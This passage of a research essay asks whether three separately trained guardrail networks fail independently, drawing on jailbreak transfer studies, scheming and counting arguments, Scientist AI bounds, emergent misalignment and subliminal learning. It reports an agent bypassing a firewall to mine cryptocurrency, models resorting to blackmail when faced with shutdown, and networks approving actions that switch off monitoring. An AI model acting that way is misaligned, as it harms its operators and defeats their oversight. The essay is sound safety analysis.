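With three pre-training runs on the same data, the share of prompts that reliably work on all three networks would be between 6.8% and 13.2%. The upper bound is the figure for two runs, since adding a third can't raise it. The lower bound is the share that reliably worked on all six models that Chang and colleagues made from each dataset's three runs. Separate pre-training runs therefore help, but much less than they would if the networks failed independently, in which case only about 1% of prompts would work on all three.

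Chang and colleagues also tested a rule that refuses a request if either of two models refuses it. They predicted that pairs of models from separate pre-training runs would outperform pairs of post-trained copies by a factor of 1.5, but the factor was 1.28. The two kinds of pair refused harmless requests about equally often.

If a developer can do only one pre-training run, training each network on different safety data seems more useful than training each on the same examples in a different order. Combining a new pre-training run with new safety data gave the least agreement between networks, with a correlation of 0.470. Each network still needs its own jailbreak testing, because the most effective attack on one is often not the most effective on another.

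Some of the remaining differences would not stop a persistent attacker. Most disagreements were matters of degree, and only about 0.2% of prompts reliably worked on one model but almost always failed on another trained on the same data. If a prompt gets past one model 90% of the time and another 50%, and each attempt is independent, it gets past both on 45% of attempts, so an attacker who can retry will soon succeed.

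An attacker can also choose the prompts that work most widely. About 0.5% of the prompts (roughly 16) reliably worked on a model from each of the 75 pre-training runs. For these prompts, the chance θ that a new run produces a network that fails is close to 1, so further runs of the same kind would add almost no protection. The classifier's errors may have inflated the number of these prompts, but an attacker needs only one.

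Chang and colleagues know of no earlier study that repeated a whole pre-training run and compared which jailbreaks worked, and no comparable study of frontier-scale models seems to exist. One reason is the amount of computation required, since even a model with 7 billion weights took about 15,000 GPU-hours per run in research they cite. They expected the gap between post-trained copies and separate runs to shrink as models grew. The gap was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. These results are too irregular to extrapolate to models that are hundreds of times larger and have had far more extensive safety training.

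## Would every network trained the same way acquire the same hidden objective?

A hidden objective could get a whole harmful plan past a network, whereas jailbreaks and adversarial examples get harmful actions past it one at a time. The guardrail's other two networks help only if they don't share the objective, and whether they share it depends largely on how the objective arose.

### Where could an unwanted goal come from?

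A developer might label a training action "safe" whenever a human reviewer approved it. Reviewers sometimes approve harmful actions, so a network that predicts their approval fits the labels better than one that predicts harm. Approval is then a proxy goal that training rewards even though nobody intended it. Nearly every run that fits the data well will learn this goal.

If the reviewers made no mistakes, predicting approval and predicting harm fit the training data equally well, and inductive bias determines which one a network learns. The BERT experiments suggest that in such cases the result can be the same in nearly every run or depend heavily on the seed.

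Networks may also pick up goals from text. Language models learn by imitating people, who have goals, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a prompt can lead a model to imitate a particular kind of person, including one who would deceive others to protect themselves. *Goals Without Authors*, from AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, argues that such goals originate in pre-training and that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, strengthens them. Someone could also plant a goal on purpose by adding documents to the training data. Networks trained the same way learn from the same text, and networks from other companies may have learned from much of it too. But a model that can imitate a character with a goal doesn't necessarily adopt the goal, and both post-training and chance may affect whether it does.

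LawZero describes a December 2025 report by Alibaba researchers that one of their AI agents opened a connection to an outside address, creating a way around the company's firewall, and used the company's graphics chips to mine cryptocurrency. We can't tell from one incident whether an agent from a second training run would have done the same.

A goal can also be an accident of one training run. A network might acquire an odd goal early on, and later training might never correct it because the goal doesn't hurt performance on the training data. Networks with different final goals may still behave the same way, because some intermediate goals, such as avoiding shutdown, help with almost any final goal.

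| Origin of the goal | Would other runs of the recipe share it? | What might remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A proxy that fits the data better than the intended goal | Nearly always | Data that no longer reward the proxy |
| A proxy that fits equally well | Sometimes | Data that distinguish the two goals |
| Imitated from text or planted in it | Often, if post-training doesn't suppress it | Different text or post-training |
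| An accident of one run | Rarely | A new run |
| An intermediate goal that serves many final goals | Possibly, even if the final goals differ | Networks with no final goals |

### Why might every run learn the same goal?

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) sets out an influential version of the worry. Training searches for weights that score well, and the network it finds may itself carry out a search, comparing possible outputs and choosing the one that does best on an objective represented inside the network. Developers never set that inner objective. Training only favours networks whose outputs score well, so any inner objective that leads to good outputs in training could result.

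A company might train an agent to resolve customers' problems using examples in which the problem was solved whenever the support ticket was marked "closed". "Closed" is a single database entry, while "the customer's problem is solved" is much more complex to represent. If training is biased towards simple solutions, every run may well produce an agent that aims to close tickets rather than solve problems.

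Suppose that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that training produces it. If one goal is 10 bits shorter than its only rival, it is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely, and three runs will all learn it about 99.7% of the time. But if the candidates are instead a thousand equally short goals, two runs will learn the same one only 0.1% of the time. A preference for simplicity therefore leads to shared goals only if one goal is clearly the simplest.

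*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives another reason to expect the same goal, at least in very capable agents that seek reward. It compares them to a bear that does tricks for fish as a cub but grows strong enough to take the fish from its trainer. An agent that understands its own training could take control of the computer that records its rewards, and would get more reward that way than by doing what people ask. If this is the best strategy for any such agent, it doesn't matter which seed the agent came from. The argument applies less clearly to a guardrail network that only classifies actions, and it assumes that training produces agents that seek reward.

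### Why might runs learn different goals?

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines schemers as AI systems that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. A schemer has to understand that it is in training and have a goal that extends beyond the current task. If doing well in training is a good way to gain power, a huge variety of goals would lead a system to scheme. One system might aim to collect gold coins forever and another to prove as many theorems as possible, but both would do what the developers reward in training. Goals that produce good performance without scheming have to be much closer to what training rewards, so there are fewer of them. Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a somewhat better-than-human system that has coherent goals, understands its situation and has gone through standard training.

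This is a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes these as arguments that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

Carlsmith also applies the idea to a network whose goal is already slightly wrong by the time it understands its training. Further training will tend to move it to a nearby goal that earns full reward, and he compares this to finding the nearest restaurant. If 100 Chinese and 10 Mexican restaurants are scattered at random around someone's house, the nearest one is Chinese about 91% of the time. Likewise, if most of the goals that earn full reward lead to scheming, the nearest one may well do so.

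He gives reasons to doubt this too. Goals that don't lead to scheming may be easier to reach, because earlier training has already pushed the network towards them. A network that collects all round gold objects needs only a small correction to collect just gold coins. Training also moves in tiny steps that must each improve performance, and there may be no such path from an honest network to a schemer. Schemers also need extra reasoning to work out that good behaviour serves their goals, which could make them perform worse.

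The counting argument has mixed implications for the guardrail. It suggests that separate runs would end up with different final goals, since each starts from a different place and has many goals nearby. But it also suggests that they would all scheme. All three networks would pass ordinary tests, and their agreement on those tests would not show what any of them would do with more power. If the three were post-trained from one base model, they would start from the same place, so even their final goals might be the same.

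### Is counting goals a good guide?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything useful. They consider a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10 to the power of 430 million functions get all 992 examples right, and almost all of them give nonsense on the remaining pairs. Counting would therefore lead us to expect nonsense, but trained networks do learn to add.

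Neural networks can also reach the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which researchers deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. The weights of these networks were usually close to those of normal ones, yet ordinary training avoided these solutions. Belrose and Pope conclude that the mistake is to treat all possible outcomes as equally likely, an assumption that works for dice only because people make dice to be fair.

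Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a separate part that stores its goal, which training could fill with almost anything. They think a network learns many habits that apply in different situations, and a goal is just our summary of them. Even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it in any general way. Suppose a hospital's system generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate, because the classifier misjudges that plan. Belrose and Pope see no reason to expect the system to blackmail the hospital's managers.

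One reply is that networks generalise well today because researchers spent years finding methods that make them do so. Those researchers could see poor generalisation in test results, whereas a schemer would do well on the same tests. Another reply is that the addition example relies on the wrong kind of count. If we count settings of the weights instead, or favour simpler functions, addition may outweigh nonsense. We would then need to know whether goals that lead to scheming are simple too, which we can't learn from the addition example.

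The experiments with random seeds also limit what the addition example can show. A network that adds correctly has generalised to new problems of the same kind, but the BERT networks did this too and still behaved very differently from one another on unusual inputs. Counting possible goals seems to give only weak evidence that training will produce schemers, but the weakness of that argument isn't evidence that schemers are unlikely.

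If Belrose and Pope are right that training data largely determine a network's goals, hidden schemers are less likely, so there is less need for redundancy. But redundancy would also be less effective, because networks trained on the same examples would be more likely to share any bad goals that do arise.

### Can different goals lead to the same approval?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that self-preservation, power-seeking and self-improvement are useful for almost any goal. There is some evidence of such behaviour across companies. In a contrived experiment that LawZero describes, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all resorted to blackmail when faced with shutdown. The three guardrail networks might therefore all approve an action that switches off monitoring, even if their final goals were quite different, because monitoring could lead the developer to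 retrain any of them.

Networks that behave similarly will not necessarily cooperate, though. A network that avoids its own shutdown has no particular reason to protect the other two. If a plan would give one network control of the company's servers, a second network that needs them for a different goal has a reason to block it. Different final goals should therefore offer some protection against plans that benefit one network, but less against plans that weaken oversight of all three.

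This protection could also fail. Carlsmith considers whether AI systems might have similar values by default, value the empowerment of AI in general, or coordinate despite having different values. He worries most about similar values and coordination. With similar values, a network would have less need to preserve its own goal, because others would pursue much the same one.

### A predictor with no goals

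Developers could avoid many of these problems if they could build a capable system that has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes such a system, called Scientist AI, which has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses these theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Both aim for the Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities we get by starting from initial probabilities, called the prior, and updating them on all the data. The prior favours short theories. As long as a question doesn't contradict itself, it has only one correct answer, so a perfect system would have no freedom to choose answers that influence the world.

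The more recent work by Bengio and colleagues concentrates on the Predictor, the part that gives the probabilities. Its training data distinguish established facts from things people said. A measurement goes in as a fact, but a claim by the Flat Earth Society goes in only as something the society said. The Predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true, and training does not reward it for imitating the people who made the claim. Bengio and colleagues specify what this sorting must achieve but do not provide a complete algorithm for it.

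Training must also never reward the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer for Brazil who predicts that the team will lose the World Cup, then plays badly to make the prediction come true. To prevent this, the Predictor learns only from a fixed set of data that its answers can't affect. It can still forecast the consequences of an answer if someone asks.

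That ability makes the Predictor useful as a guardrail. Suppose a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before releasing this figure, the surrounding software requests estimates of how likely harm is if the user sees it and if the user doesn't. If the difference is too large, the software withholds the figure.

These measures are meant to prevent goals that come from imitation or from rewards for influencing the world. But training is imperfect, and it might still, by chance, produce a Predictor that underestimates harm in just the way a dangerous plan requires.

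### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

Bengio and colleagues try to limit the chance of this mathematically. They consider all the predictors that training on one fixed dataset might produce, depending on the initial weights and other random factors. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never releasing a prediction. The argument has four steps:

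1. Sort all possible predictors into narrow levels according to their loss, which here measures how far they are from the posterior.
2. At each level, find the share of dangerous predictors among those with random initial weights. Call the largest such share R.
3. Let C be the largest factor by which training can increase the dangerous share at any level.
4. Training moves predictors from high losses to low ones, but at no level can the dangerous share exceed C × R. The share across all levels can't exceed it either.

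The result is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous at any level, and training increases that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) explains why R would be so small by comparing a dangerous predictor to a winning strategy in Go. If only 1 move in 100 is good and a player needs about 100 good moves in a row, random play wins with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues give a similar example about a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, a guardrail might have to make 100 mistakes for each user. If each mistake had a probability of 1 in 100 and all were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

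This is also a counting argument, but it reaches the opposite conclusion from Carlsmith's because here the dangerous systems are the rare ones. Belrose and Pope's objection also applies to it. Winning strategies are a tiny fraction of all ways to play Go, yet training finds them easily because it rewards winning. Bengio and colleagues include C in their bound for this reason, and they argue that it should be small because nothing in the Predictor's training rewards harmful outcomes.

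The 10,000 mistakes also need not be separate coincidences. A single internal rule, such as "whatever this company does is safe", could produce them all. Bengio and colleagues say that the chatbot figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. They also give a more detailed bound:

dangerous share at one loss level ≤ N × e^(K + K₀) × e^(−dΨ).

N is the number of patterns of mistakes that would let the harm through. K₀ accounts for initial weights that already favour such patterns, and K accounts for training that favours them. The last factor limits how common any one pattern is. There, d is roughly the number of ways predictors at that level can differ, which is enormous, and Ψ measures how unusual the harmful mistakes are. Normally the last factor should be so small that the others hardly matter. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be small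 if the harmful mistakes lie along "flat" directions, in which predictions can change a lot while the loss hardly changes. A simple rule that affects only rare situations could produce mistakes of this kind.

The guarantee therefore depends on several assumptions, which Bengio and colleagues state openly:

- Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss, and training does not make them much more common.
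- Neither the prior nor the data come from someone who chose them to cause harm.
- A predictor that matched the posterior exactly would be safe behind the guardrail.
- The harm requires many coordinated mistakes or very large ones, and nobody deliberately misuses the predictor.

Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones. This might prove that a claimed value is too low, but it could not prove that the value is right.

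### What happens with three runs?

The guarantee covers a single Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave systems of several interacting Predictors to future work. If each of the guardrail's three training runs has at most a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous predictor, the chance that all three do is at most 10⁻¹⁸, provided the runs are independent.

However, C and R are properties of the recipe, so if they are larger than the developer thinks, they are larger for every run. Suppose that R is one in a billion, but a pattern in the data happens to lead training towards dangerous predictors and increases their share a billionfold. C × R is then 1, and the bound no longer rules anything out. If 95% of runs were then dangerous, all three would be dangerous 86% of the time. Bengio and colleagues call such a pattern accidental because nobody rewarded the harm, but the same data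 would influence every run in the same way, whatever the seed.

Three dangerous predictors might still protect against one another if they are dangerous in different ways. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely patterns of mistakes, and a plan that relies on one pattern would fail against any other. All three predictors would then share a pattern only once in a million cases. This protection disappears if the data favour one pattern.

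The runs would have even more in common if the posterior itself were flawed. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* discusses a worry, which it attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that a theory could explain the data well and also contain a hidden agenda. For example, the theory might explain part of the data as the work of a strategic actor who behaves honestly for now to gain trust.

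*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* considers a shared hidden objective unlikely for two reasons. A hidden agenda makes a theory longer, and just 10 extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable under the prior. Planning for the agenda would also take computing power away from making accurate predictions. The first reason is weaker if including an actor with that agenda helps the theory explain the data. If it makes each of 1,000 records 1% more probable, the theory gains a factor of about 21,000, which outweighs the 1,024-fold penalty.

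Bengio and colleagues reply that a predictor can model a malicious actor without being one. If the posterior includes such an actor, it should assign a high probability to the harm the actor would do, which would make the guardrail block more actions. People could also discover the actor by asking the system to explain the data. This is a good answer as long as the posterior assigns a high probability of harm to the actor's plans, but it may not if the data contain too little evidence of that harm.

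In that case, the three networks would offer no protection against the plan. They have the same data and prior, so they all approximate the same posterior, and more computing power would only bring them closer to it. The bound wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it uses the posterior to judge how much harm a predictor would cause. If the posterior underestimates the harm, a predictor that matches it perfectly counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantee is relative to the posterior, and that whether the data are good enough to recognise the relevant dangers is a separate question.

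### When nobody knows what kind of recipe it is

A developer is therefore unsure whether a training recipe usually produces good networks or bad ones. Carlsmith's 25% estimate for scheming illustrates this uncertainty. If it meant that each run independently had a 25% chance of producing a schemer, three networks would all be schemers 1.6% of the time. But if it meant a 25% chance that practically every run produces a schemer, all three would be schemers about 25% of the time.

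Suppose that 90% of the recipes a developer might use produce a bad objective in 1% of runs, and the other 10% produce it in 95% of runs. The developer can't tell which kind of recipe they have. The chance that one network is bad is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 10.4%,

and the chance that three networks from the same recipe are all bad is

0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.95³ = 8.6%.

If the developer had treated the runs as independent, they would have calculated 0.104³ = 0.11%, which is 76 times too low. The table shows the results for other numbers of networks.

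| Networks | All bad, same recipe | All bad, if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 6.0% | about 1 in 7 billion |

Almost all of the remaining risk is that the recipe is one of the bad ones. The mathematics is the same as for inputs on which θ varies, except that here the variation is between recipes. Using three networks from three recipes would reduce the risk to 0.11%, but only if faults in the recipes were independent. That is unlikely if the recipes use much the same web text.

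The same reasoning applies to the bound on dangerous predictors. If a developer is 99% sure that the bound's assumptions hold and that the risk is therefore one in a million, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the 1% chance that the developer is wrong. Training two more networks with the same recipe may do little to reduce that risk.

Learning more about one network can help far more than adding others. If a completely reliable examination showed that one network was bad, the chance that the next network trained the same way was also bad would rise from 10.4% to 87%. If it showed that the first network was good, that chance would fall to 1.5%. Such an examination is hard to find because a network with a hidden objective can pass ordinary tests.

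## What do models with known misaligned behaviour show about sharing?

Hidden objectives are hard to study because nobody knows which networks have them. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by deliberately causing misbehaviour and comparing the models that acquire it. These experiments so far suggest that the training data largely determine whether a model misbehaves and in which situations, while some details depend on the seed. But most of these models come from a single pre-training run, so they don't represent separately trained networks well.

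### Bad examples in one field, bad behaviour in many

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that a language model acquires from fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) credit its discovery to Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with deliberate security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Later experiments produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of dangerous sports.

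These models usually misbehave only some of the time. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on each of the three kinds of advice. On questions about other topics, 27% to 35% of the answers were coherent but misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that such rates depend on the dataset, the model and the training set-up. The choice of examples within a dataset also affects the rate. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selection of 5% of the bad examples gave a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while another selection gave only 20%.

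Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested where the misbehaviour spreads, using twelve sets of bad examples that combined three topics with four tasks, such as giving advice and summarising. Misbehaviour spread more strongly to the same task on a new topic than to a new task on the same topic. This is a bad sign for a guardrail because its networks all perform one task. If some training examples approve harmful payments, the networks may learn to approve harmful server commands too.

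### Do misaligned models share a direction?

If every misaligned model represented its misbehaviour in the same way, a developer could look for that one pattern in all three guardrail networks. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reported evidence of such a shared representation. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the method finds a direction in activation space by subtracting a model's average activations during aligned answers from its average activations during misaligned ones. Two directions have a cosine similarity of 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular, and random directions in thousands of dimensions have a similarity close to 0. Soligo and colleagues found similarities mostly above 0.8 between the directions from models fine-tuned on different datasets.

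Researchers can test what a direction does by removing it. If h is the model's activations and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, they replace h with

h − (h · v)v,

which deletes the part of the activations that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. According to Haseeb and Tahir, Soligo and colleagues used a direction from one model to suppress misbehaviour in another.

Li and colleagues dispute that the direction is universal. They suspected that data format mattered, because the medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of requests for advice. They therefore added a dataset of insecure code and rewrote other datasets as code without changing their content. For example, one dataset teaches a model unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the model completes a program that returns this preference.

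| Base model | Fine-tuning datasets compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

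The Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.28%.

Removing the second direction unsurprisingly failed to help, since it was almost perpendicular to the first. It is harder to explain why misbehaviour increased, but perhaps activity along that direction had been suppressing it. The test is good evidence against a universal remedy. It is weak evidence about what the direction does, because it used one pair of models and the eight questions from the original discovery, and none of its three conditions removed a random direction.

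The two studies are compatible because the directions were similar when the datasets were similar and differed when the datasets had different formats, even with the same base model. Three guardrail networks fine-tuned from one base on the same bad examples may well share a direction, but a developer can't count on recognising it from an earlier case.

Networks with different directions can also fail in similar ways. Li and colleagues measured how far each test prompt was from the average fine-tuning prompt in the base model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the more the fine-tuned model misbehaved on it, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. These figures are for groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the strongest correlation, so individual answers are less predictable. Still, if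 two networks represent the same prompts as similar, the same bad data should make them misbehave on many of the same prompts.

### What do the base model and the data each contribute?

Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components as well as shared directions. An attention head is a part of a language model that moves information between tokens. They copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original Qwen model, and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards the misalignment direction. Three of the five most influential heads, out of 368 candidates, were the same in all three models.

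They then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports recommendations | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another, this restored 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on which answers the model preferred.

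These heads matter, although the tests used only nine prompts. It is less clear why the three models share them. All three inherited their heads from one base model, and a few of those heads may be well placed to affect tone or caution whatever the fine-tuning data. The three datasets are also the advice-style ones, which were already known to produce similar directions. In a model from another pre-training run, the head in the same position would probably do something else.

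Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, examined training dynamics, the prior model and the data in turn. To study training dynamics, they fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice with various schedules for how fast the weights change. They hoped to find a schedule that taught the model the bad advice without making it misbehave more broadly, but none did. Models that fitted the advice equally well were about equally misaligned.

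The prior model mattered more. The activations that a question produced before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how the model behaved on that question afterwards. But fine-tuning the model on different datasets led to misbehaviour on somewhat different questions, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the data have an influence of their own.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026), a second paper from Soligo's group, suggests why changing the schedule didn't help. It shows that a model can learn to give bad advice in only one field, but that this takes an additional training penalty. Without the penalty, the broad solution fits the data better and is more robust to disturbances. This inductive bias turns a narrow fault in the data into a broad fault in the model. If other pre-training runs have the same bias, retraining with a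 new seed will not remove the problem.

### Would a different base model help?

The main uncertainty is whether the preference holds in other runs. Nearly all these comparisons are between models fine-tuned from the same base, so the models are not independently trained. Jailbreak experiments by Chang and colleagues showed that copies of one pre-training run share nearly all of their weaknesses, so misaligned copies might resemble one another for reasons that have little to do with the fine-tuning data.

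*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it reports on four models from two developers, all fine-tuned on the same data. Every training example was acceptable in its own context. One dataset, for instance, contains advice that researchers keep their data so that others can check their results. After training on it, the models were more likely to recommend that a mobile app keep its users' sensitive data.

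| Topic of the test questions | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality, all four models | 0.6% to 3.4% | 29.2% to 51.1% |
| Privacy, all four models | 0.2% to 2.4% | 11.9% to 31.2% |
| Physical safety, two Qwen models | 6.3% to 6.9% | 17.0% to 18.3% |
| Physical safety, two Llama models | 20.9% to 25.8% | 27.2% to 31.4% |

Misalignment rose in all twelve combinations of model and topic. Using base models from two companies would therefore not have protected a developer who fine-tuned them on this data. But the rates alone don't show how often the models failed on the same questions.

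The misbehaviour mostly stayed within the matching topic, and general alignment tests barely detected it. Filtering out bad examples would not have helped, since each example was fine by itself. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that corrupted training data can pass safety screening. Every network trained on such data would then be exposed.

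### Which goal does an agent learn?

Small game-playing agents take so little compute to train that researchers can train hundreds from scratch and see directly what the random seed changes. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a coin game in which the coin was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze likewise went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

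Langosco and colleagues report that this behaviour was consistent across several random seeds. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the coin experiment and found the same result, so inductive bias favoured the same goal each time. However, agents were much more likely to go for the coin when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

The result of another maze experiment depended more on the random seed. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because it had learned the colour and not the shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this preference with more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze.

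Ramanauskas and Şimşek began with 100 agents that differed only in their seed, which set both the initial weights and the training mazes. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. This is probably because an agent receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either channel, and which one it relies on is largely a matter of chance. When they removed the background textures and offered a red line and a green one, the agents with a preference were split about evenly.

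A developer who had tested these agents only with the red line would have concluded that the recipe nearly always produces the same goal. Testing with the green line revealed a difference that the agents' earlier agreement had hidden, whereas the usual worry is that agreement on ordinary tests hides a shared fault. A few tests therefore can't establish whether a goal depends on the seed.

Some behaviour was very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one was highly capable but strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If each run independently has a 1 in 512 chance of such a quirk, the chance that three runs all have it is about 1 in 134 million. Redundancy therefore works extremely well against accidents like this. A developer who trained only one network could not anticipate the quirk or average it away.

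In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) rewarded maze agents for reaching one object, and in many cases then trained them to reach another. The agents had fairly consistent preferences among objects, even in combinations they had never encountered. A simple mathematical model could predict these preferences well from the training history alone. This suggests that the training data determined the preferences, because the accidents of a single run could not be predicted from its training history. But the experiment did not measure variation between seeds, because it had only one agent per training history and the two-stage agents were trained from copies of a few one-stage agents.

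Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second, even when the second stage no longer rewarded them. If language models behave similarly, a goal acquired in pre-training could survive three separate rounds of post-training and end up in all three guardrail networks.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer might train all three guardrail networks on data that another model generated. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that such data can pass on traits that nobody can see in it, an effect they called subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers that contain anything but numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student sometimes starts naming cats as its favourite animal.

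Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, report that Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer between models with independent starting weights, and explained the effect by shared ones. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix J describe how strongly each weight affects each output. The teacher's outputs then change by about Jd. A student that starts from the original weights and takes a small step towards copying these outputs moves in the direction JᵀJd, and

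d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, including lists of numbers, therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or at least not away. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee disappears.

Tang and colleagues tested the limits of this in small models, where they could vary the starting weights, data order and architecture separately. They compared each student with controls trained on numbers from a model without the trait. The table gives the share of students that favoured the animal more than every control did, and how much the trait typically grew in those students.

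| What differed between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase in the animal's probability among them |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can therefore transfer without shared starting weights, but transfer was by far the strongest within a single model. In the OLMo family, models that shared only their starting weights showed no more transfer than models that shared neither starting weights nor training text. However, when the student generated its own text and was trained on the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token, traits passed between different models about as readily as within one. Developers increasingly use this method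 in post-training.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider the effect fragile. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and keeps the original ones fixed. In their experiments, transfer was strongest with a moderate number of added weights and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. Transfer also depended on the instructions given before the conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the instructions used in training and in 12.9% with no instructions, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

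Nief and colleagues also found that whether a student picked up the trait depended much more on the seed used to generate the numbers than on the seed used to train the student. Three students trained on the same numbers would therefore tend to have the same outcome.

Askin and colleagues showed that misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless trait such as a fondness for wolves. The training prompts affected how much misalignment a student acquired, while the teacher determined which topics and tasks the misalignment affected most. Every student began as a copy of the model the teacher was made from, which is probably the easiest case for transfer. If three guardrail networks were post-trained to imitate one misaligned teacher, and all of them shared the teacher's base model, they would probably misbehave on the same topics and tasks.

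### Do different backdoors use the same machinery?

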